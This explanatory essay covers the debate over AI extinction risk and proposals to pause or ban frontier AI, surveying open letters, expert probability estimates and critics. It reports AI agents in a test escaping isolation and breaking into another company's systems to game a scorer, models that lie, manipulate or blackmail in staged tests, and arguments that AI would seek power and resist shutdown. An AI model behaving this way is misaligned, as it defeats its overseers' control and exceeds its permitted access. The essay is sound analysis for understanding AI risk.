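# Should AI extinction risk take priority? The arguments over pausing AI development

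## What is the argument about, and who is in it?

Several artificial intelligence (AI) companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most kinds of mental work. Some researchers on those projects, along with some company heads, politicians and campaigners, believe that such systems could kill everyone or permanently take control from humans. They want companies, regulators and the public to treat this risk as a top priority, and many of them want the work slowed, halted or outlawed. Their critics call the danger speculative, say that focusing on it distracts from harms AI already does, or suspect the biggest companies of exaggerating it to get rules that suit them. Specialists had argued about this for years before two open letters brought the debate to wide public attention in 2023. By the autumn of 2026, the US president and the leaders of Congress were taking sides.

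*Extinction risk* is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. *AI takeover*, or loss of control, means that AI systems gain lasting power over events and humans cannot take it back, whether or not anyone dies. Either could happen without the other. People might survive a takeover but have no say in their future, and a small group might use a perfectly obedient AI system to design a pathogen that kills everyone. The journalist Herb Scribner, quoted in The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, describes a similar split between catastrophes in which malevolent humans turn AI into a weapon and those in which humans lose control of it.

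*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term covers different models as AI improves. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that defined the frontier in March 2023, is now far behind it. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. It was still a prospect in November 2026, when Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote in a post that it "is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported the post.

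*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. It failed in July 2026, for example, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of it and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. The worry is that if each generation helps to build the next one faster, people will have less and less time to check what they have made. The New Indian Express notes that a closed loop, with little or no human help, does not exist yet. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says a partial version is already emerging across the industry, including at Anthropic.

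### Two questions that people merge

The argument is about whether the risk of extinction from AI deserves priority over other problems, and whether a *pause*, a temporary halt to training or developing AI above some stated level, is the right response to it. Many people fear extinction but oppose a pause, though public argument tends to treat the two questions as one.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes plainly about the chance that everyone dies. He also says that, until the Hugging Face break-in, he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, because the tools for doing it were poor and it was too early. He wanted more safety research and preparation for a later intervention.

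People can also want a halt without worrying about human extinction, for example because they expect mass unemployment or a flood of propaganda. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and the statement he attached objected to AI that grooms children and serves advertisements but did not mention extinction.

How large the danger is and whether a pause would reduce it are separate questions, and an argument about one often settles nothing about the other. At a *New York Times* DealBook panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, called for a pause on frontier training. The brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). If Hodak is right, that is a serious objection to a pause, but it doesn't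 change the size of the danger. Likewise, proof that the danger is large would not show that a pause reduces it.

### From voluntary promises to a permanent ban

The proposals range from very light restrictions to very heavy ones. At the light end, companies keep developing AI under safeguards they choose themselves. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, takes this view and says that industries can "self-regulate". Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both say they will voluntarily take in *embedded evaluators*, outside safety assessors who work inside the company with employee-like access.

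Mandatory testing goes a step further. Mowshowitz wants the law to require transparency, better tests and better safety protocols. A company that could not pass the tests would have to stop training frontier models until it could, while its rivals could continue.

*Pacing* means deliberately slowing capability gains, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei proposes checkpoints at defined levels of capability, where a developer would have to produce evidence of specific safety properties before taking its model further or releasing it. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, he thinks the slower pace is worthwhile only if companies spend the extra time on safeguards. His proposal is hard to separate from mandatory testing, since each checkpoint is a test, but he also aims to slow all frontier developers together.

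In a coordinated pause, several companies or states each stop development only if the others do too. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded the campaign group PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. The group wants a halt to training the most powerful general AI systems and an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee the field.

The strictest proposal is a *ban*, a prohibition with no end date, which usually covers only superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar included one in a September 2026 bill, alongside a temporary pause on advanced AI. Their definition of superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, includes systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This is much broader than defining it as AI that is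 smarter than humans at everything.

### Four public texts

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological dangers, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act. The laboratories were to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. The signatories included Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell; and, as The Decoder reported, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models.

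As Marcus's signature suggests, people could sign the letter without believing in all the risks it listed, which included propaganda, job losses and loss of control. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute told readers who thought human-level AI was hype, "That's OK". It also admitted that somebody had maliciously added false names to the early list, so the total of 31,810 signatures deserves a little caution. No leading company paused, and when the six months ended in September 2023, the institute called for regulation.

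Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety took nearly the opposite approach on 30 May 2023 with its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They asked for no policy, which made it possible for leaders of the companies racing to build AI to sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all did, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and several professors at Chinese universities. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but Meta's did not, as the organisers noted in *Statement on AI Extinction*.

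One of the two texts from 2023 proposed a remedy but left open the reasons for it. The other was about how much priority the risk should get, and it proposed no remedy. Readers understandably came to blend them.

The Future of Life Institute followed with its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The list of signatories was deliberately mixed in its politics. It included Hinton and Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The institute later counted more than 134,000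 signatures.

Russell, who signed the call for a prohibition, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). He has a point, since the signatories named the conditions for ending the prohibition. But nobody knows how to meet the scientific condition today, and a prohibition that might last for decades would feel much like a ban to the companies under it.

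More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published the most recent of the four, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

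That is a request for brakes. It is not a request to press them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* drew the distinction clearly, but much of the coverage lost it. Gold, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, told CNN's readers that staff had urged the government to slow development, which they had not. (Altman did suggest in a podcast the same week that a slower pace might become necessary.)

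The modest wording let people with quite different opinions sign the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his name, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes the governance will not sprawl. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would like the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, says he does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

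Many of the industry's leaders supported the text. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Only a small share of ordinary staff signed. Mowshowitz reproduces Andrew Trask's first-day count, which used headcounts from LinkedIn and found 546 signatures at Anthropic (9.8% of employees), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%). Musk's AI company was notably absent. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the low percentages are weak evidence that those who didn't sign disagreed.

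### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

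The slogan got more attention than Coxon's argument. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, but did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the hazard carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make such a decision by themselves. He was also more hopeful than the headlines suggested. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him as optimistic about pacing agreements between US companies, though he thought that preventing a global race might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

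Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies advertise the danger to make their products look all-powerful. Coxon denied that the fear was a "marketing stunt", and he had less reason than most to promote the industry because he was leaving it. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. These statements are decent evidence that people inside the companies sincerely believe in the danger, but their sincerity doesn't show that they are right.

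Within days, industry leaders added their support. Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* that David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, argued that merely slowing down would not prevent extinction. Some employees also went further than their bosses. When Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence, its public supporters included staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

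The rejections came mostly from the political right, for different reasons. Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax". Johnson said that hurried regulation would lose the race with China. Vice President JD Vance did not dispute the danger, but told the companies that they already had the power to prevent it: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." The conservative magazine *National Review* distrusted the warnings from Amodei and Altman because they lead the industry and would gain if government entrenched their position.

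Positions had hardened by early December. According to UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency*, Amodei and Altman had again said publicly that the industry must slow down. Sanders had promised to revive his bill in January. The table groups the main camps by the response they favour, and some people belong in more than one row.

| Camp | What it wants | Who speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
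| Voluntary safeguards | Companies police themselves, with no new legal limits that might help China | Donald Trump, Mike Johnson, JD Vance |
| Mandatory testing | A legal duty to test, and a halt for any company that cannot pass | Zvi Mowshowitz |
| Pacing | The means to slow capability gains across the frontier, and agreements to use them | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis |
| Pause | A temporary stop to frontier training, ideally by all major developers together | Dan Hendrycks, PauseAI |
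| Ban on superintelligence | A permanent prohibition (Sanders and Casar), or one that lasts until scientists and the public agree to lift it (the 2025 signatories) | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio |

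## How likely is AI to kill or disempower humanity?

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is one of dozens in circulation, and they run from almost zero to almost certain. People in the field call the number *p(doom)*, the probability of doom. Questions about it multiplied after Anthropic's researchers spoke out, as Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported. Most people who give a high number rely on the same argument, which has four premises:

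1. Companies will build AI systems much more capable than people at nearly all mental work.
2. The goals those systems act on may differ from the goals their developers intended.
3. Systems with such goals would have reasons to gain power and to resist correction.
4. If they tried to take power, they could succeed.

If all four hold, the result is an AI takeover. Extinction would also require the systems in control to kill everyone, either on purpose or by using up what people need to live.

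Companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, so the dispute over premise 1 is about whether they can, and how soon. Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, and later ran safety at the US government's main AI agency. In his Hinton Lectures, he predicted much faster progress within a year or two, as AI automates AI research (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He thinks this could soon produce billions of agents that outperform the best humans at almost everything. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Gary Marcus both deny that language models can lead to superintelligence.

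Premise 2 comes from how developers train AI models. Instead of writing a goal into a model, they reward outputs that score well and hope that it learns the intended aim, though some trick might score just as well. Christiano says that models trained this way increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people for high scores, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes staged tests in which models deceived researchers or resorted to blackmail. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, is among those who find this premise weaker than it was. He believes that alignment research is going better than expected but still puts the risk at 25%, according to Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*.

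An AI system can have a reason to seek power without wanting power for its own sake. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any long-term goal, and a system cannot finish its task if somebody switches it off. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008. LeCun, the best-known critic of premise 3, thinks people are projecting their own evolved urges onto machines.

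Premise 4 has drawn the widest range of objections. Hinton told the BBC that AI could cause chaos "just by talking to people", and could also design viruses and carry out devastating cyberattacks (interview in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, International Business Times). David Krueger argues that people may simply give AI the power. As AI automates more of the economy, he told the Los Angeles Times, "we are handing over more and more power to it" (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Biologists and engineers reply that the physical world is much harder to master than a computer network.

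### How small disagreements become large ones

One way to get a total is to give each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply. A worried reader might choose 90%, 60%, 80% and 60%:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.26

That is a 26% chance of AI takeover. A less worried reader who chooses 50%, 30%, 40% and 30% gets 1.8%. Each of these figures is only about half the earlier one, and none looks extreme, but the result is lower by a factor of 14. If half of all takeovers would kill everyone, the chances of extinction are about 13% and 0.9%.

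Nobody has data that could settle whether the probability of premise 3 is 80% or 40%, so two careful people with the same evidence can reach overall estimates that differ more than tenfold. A careful person's own estimate can also change substantially. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used a six-step version of the argument in 2021 to estimate a risk of about 5% by 2070, and about a year later he raised it to above 10%.

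The method has its own biases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long complained that almost anything looks unlikely once someone splits it into enough steps. People hesitate to put any single step near 100%, and they forget that other routes lead to the same outcome. The multiplication above, for instance, leaves out the possibility that a small group of people uses an obedient AI to kill everyone else.

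### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in of July 2026 is the nearest thing to real-world evidence on these premises. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They found that the agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

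The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI is one of the best-resourced AI developers in the world, but it did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its technical report.

The motive seems to have been rather dull. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and no one has found a plan to harm people. They broke into another company's systems because access there looked useful for getting a better score. That is decent evidence for premise 2, since their developers intended no such thing, and for a modest version of premise 3, since the agents gained access to things as a means to an unrelated end. (It was a hacking test, so they were already doing the kind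 of work OpenAI had set them. What went wrong was where they did it.)

Christiano thinks the episode unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, since the agents ended up controlling the computer cluster that ran their own test. Unlike in a takeover, he says, the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) goes further, describing the summer's swarms of agents as a series of secret "civilizations" that acquired resources, appointed leaders and investigated their own mortality. But "civilization" suggests lasting aims, and METR's finding about the scorer points to something much narrower.

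The break-in is weak evidence for premise 4. The agents got into a company whose staff were not expecting them, which is very different from keeping power while governments try to take it back. OpenAI moved to contain them once it had traced the attack. Months before the break-in, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, judged that AI systems were getting closer to the abilities needed for loss of control but were still well short of them, according to Business Today's summary. Hubinger also rates the danger from today's models as low, though he is alarmed about later ones.

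### What the individual estimates refer to

Newspapers print personal estimates side by side, though the people who gave them were often estimating different things. Hubinger's is among the clearest because he specified both an event and a period in his post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He was giving his own view, not Anthropic's. Hinton said the same week that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

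Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a higher number. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), an essay for TIME, he put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, for some years he would say only that the risk lay between 10% and 90%, because he did not trust himself to be more exact, and then he decided that the honest thing was to take the middle. His 50% therefore mostly reflects how little he thinks anyone knows, so it would be a mistake to compare it as a measurement with Hubinger's figure, which is a fifth as large.

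*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years, but only if governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together. His estimate is a warning about that course of action rather than an unconditional prediction.

Dario Amodei said in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That could include outcomes most people would survive, such as a permanent dictatorship or a war, so the figure is not an estimate of extinction, though many people have since quoted it as one.

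*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Christiano at 46% in a passage about extinction, though it warns that definitions of doom vary. In the 2023 post where that number appeared, 46% was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future, in any way, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He has since become more pessimistic, and now says that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He hopes for better odds than that, but believes the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic policies. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September Christiano also wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

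At the pessimistic end, Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told an interviewer that the odds are "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". He has not paid into his pension for about ten years, according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. His co-author, Yudkowsky, prefers not to give a percentage but says that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies.

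| Person | Estimate | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | More than 50% | Humans no longer around | 10 years | None stated |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies | No end date | None stated |
| Paul Christiano | "Coin flip" | AI takeover | None stated | People build AI as fast and easily as they can |
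| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton | About 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None stated |
| Yann LeCun | Less than 0.01% | Extinction | None stated | None stated |

These are also the people who chose to give a number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI agreed publicly that the situation was frightening but said he did not know his probability of "literal extinction", so he is missing from such lists. In the autumn of 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a probability of at least 10% and called that absurdly high. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade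 acknowledges that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that people from safety teams are overrepresented.

### What surveys of researchers have found

Surveys include people who would not post an estimate on X. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, started the largest series in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of disempowerment. Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

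AI Impacts ran the next round of its survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. On the same general question, the median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question combined, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

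These surveys show that the typical published AI researcher, and not only the staff of a few companies, takes the danger seriously, but they can't establish more than that. The question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so the answers don't show how many respondents expected everyone to die. The answers also depend so much on wording that they shouldn't be treated as precise. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents about a narrower event, in which the catastrophe happens because humans cannot control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader event, even though the broader event includes the narrower one and so must be at least as likely.

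The dates researchers forecast also depended on the question. In the latest round, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts admits that it cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. Still, the first date is strikingly earlier than it was in 2016, when researchers forecast 2061.

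Critics also suspect that worried researchers are more likely to respond to the survey. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 sample for this kind of bias, and AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that critics underrate its methods. AI Impacts also thinks that staff of frontier companies are underrepresented because they now publish less, which could bias the results in the opposite direction. A public debate at Harvard shows how much self-selection can matter. The organisers put nearly the same question to the audience beforehand, and the mean answer was 50.5%.

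In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, such as deepfakes, over the next thirty years, while 46% were that concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. In another study, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Portfolio points out that this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more from day to day about something else. The researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should develop, with 34% preferring a faster pace than at the time and 34% a slower one.

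Another survey is less relevant to extinction than headlines have suggested. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030 if nothing changes. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is less than the damage done by Hurricane Katrina.

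### Forecasters who argued for months

Superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed about the risk of extinction after months of debate, which suggests that not having heard each other's arguments was not the only reason they disagreed. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a US nonprofit, had 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, exchange written arguments for several months with 80 specialists in various dangers. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. People still cite both numbers, often one without the other. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the lower one, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the higher.

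The institute tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI risk and half sceptical. After weeks of discussion, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The groups understood each other's positions well enough, but they had different basic assumptions about how the world works, particularly how readily it changes and how well people cope when it does.

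In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. That should lower confidence in the superforecasters' doubts about premise 1, but it has little bearing on whether humans would lose a struggle against such systems.

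More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts from 19 May to 10 June 2026, just before the break-in. It asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period, which would be over 830 million of today's 8.3 billion people. The median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 5% and 10% if AI can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The same experts would presumably consider extinction less likely, since it would require everyone to die.

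The fivefold jump says a good deal about the wider dispute. Much of the disagreement over doom is really disagreement over how capable AI will be, and how soon. (The forecasters had a reason for linking speed to danger, namely that fast progress leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt.)

### AI as a normal technology

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have made the most developed case against the argument for extinction risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and with people in charge throughout. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should control, rather than as a new species.

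The argument starts from the difference between inventing a method and getting the world to use it. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. Hospitals and banks will be slow to adopt AI for similar reasons, and regulators will slow them further wherever mistakes are dangerous. An AI model might beat people at every written test and still have little effect on the world for years. If so, premise 1 could come true and matter much less than it sounds.

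Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that humans dominate the planet more because of their tools and institutions than their brains, and that humans will have AI as a tool too. They doubt that superintelligence would be far better than skilled people in fields such as predicting world politics, where chance limits even a perfect reasoner.

Some skeptics doubt that an AI with misaligned goals would ruin the world by following an instruction too literally. They argue that no one would put a system in charge of anything important if it misread its instructions in small jobs. If alignment did fail, they add, engineers could still rely on narrow permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs, which other industries have used for decades.

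This is a strong case, and much of it is probably right about AI in offices and hospitals, but it is weakest when applied to AI research. AI companies can use AI to build better AI without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Such recursive self-improvement could therefore avoid most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They might answer that research has bottlenecks too, such as the time that large experiments take and the supply of chips, but nobody yet knows how much those would slow progress.

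The break-in fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's account of who gets power. OpenAI had not put its agents in charge of anything important, yet they got into another company's systems while taking a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that the ordinary controls they recommend had failed, and that better ones would have stopped the break-in. That defence depends on companies in a race installing those controls properly and keeping them ahead of systems that are getting better at evading them.

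The two sides agree on some important points. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* with researchers behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years and may kill everyone. They agreed that alignment is unsolved and that very powerful general AI, if built and deployed in the near future, would not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such AI that soon. Evidence on timing will keep arriving, unlike evidence on most other questions in the debate.

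### LeCun, Marcus and the physical world

LeCun's near-zero estimate rests on two separate beliefs. The first is that language models lack abilities that intelligence requires, such as understanding the physical world and planning, so highly capable AI will need a different design. The second is that such a design can be safe. He expects engineers to give it objectives and guardrails from the start and to improve it step by step, as they did with jet engines. He also thinks the urge to dominate evolved in social animals, and that a machine will have it only if somebody builds it in.

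If LeCun is right about language models, the danger is further off but still there, since companies would presumably build the better design too. His point about evolution is a good answer to science fiction but not to Omohundro's argument, which doesn't depend on instinct. Pursuing a test score was enough to lead agents to break into Hugging Face, and they showed no sign of an urge to dominate anyone. LeCun's jet-engine comparison raises a harder problem. Engineers made flying safe by learning from crashes, which works only if people survive the early failures. LeCun thinks they will, but Irving fears, as his essay's title suggests, that the important lessons will come too late.

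Marcus signed the 2023 pause letter. In an essay that year, he argued that people confuse the risk from AI with the risk from superhuman AI, and that unreliable systems with too much access are already dangerous. However, he considers literal extinction unlikely because humans are numerous, resourceful and spread across the planet. His argument challenges the idea that a catastrophe would kill everyone, but still allows for very serious disasters.

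Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts a scenario that many pessimists mention, in which AI creates a pathogen. In an interview for Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compared biological engineering to Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. If such engineering were easy, he said, designing drugs would be too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that a smarter AI could trick humans into doing the laboratory work, and Soares suggested that it might use an automated laboratory instead.

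Xing has the stronger argument about current systems. His objection is harder to assess for superintelligence, because Soares and Larsen assume a system far better at biology than he is. The pessimists' reply depends heavily on that assumption and is almost impossible to refute because of it. However, an AI would not need a pathogen to take over if people had already given it control of the economy and the weapons.

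### Are the numbers worth anything?

Some critics reject such estimates altogether. In a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor examine what the estimates could be based on. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of millions of crashes, but there are no records of species building superintelligence. Scientists can calculate the probability of some events from a well-tested theory, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a feeling expressed as a number.

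Superforecasters earned their reputation on elections, wars and prices, and that record cannot show whether 0.38% is a better estimate of the risk of extinction than 3%. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to a type of event that happens once in ten thousand times. That forecast is a hundred times too high, but the usual scoring methods will barely penalize it, because the event almost never occurs.

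Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, reaches a similar view from the spread of the estimates. The Irish Times notes that one group of nine forecasters put the chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, far from the superforecasters' estimate. Véliz writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She also suspects that what people want affects what they expect. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. She says the forecasts of doom give so few details that nobody can prove or disprove them.

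Khlaaf's objection succeeds against only some versions of the argument. Researchers can test whether today's models deceive their developers or take access they weren't given. The results could have been reassuring, but on the whole they have not been. Nobody can safely test the final claim, that a future system would defeat humanity, so pessimists ought to hold it with less confidence than many of them do.

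Véliz, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the numbers are too uncertain to support fine comparisons. A policy shouldn't depend on whether the risk is 5% or 10%, because nobody can tell which it is. But not knowing a probability is no reason to treat it as small. Véliz also relies on an estimate when she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Whether governments should act on such an uncertain danger is a separate question.

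The same doubts apply to the very low estimates. Someone who gave each of the four premises a 10% chance would arrive at 0.01%. To go below that, as LeCun does, a person has to be nearly certain that at least one premise is false, and there is no record of past superintelligences to support that certainty either.

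## Should an uncertain extinction risk come before present harms?

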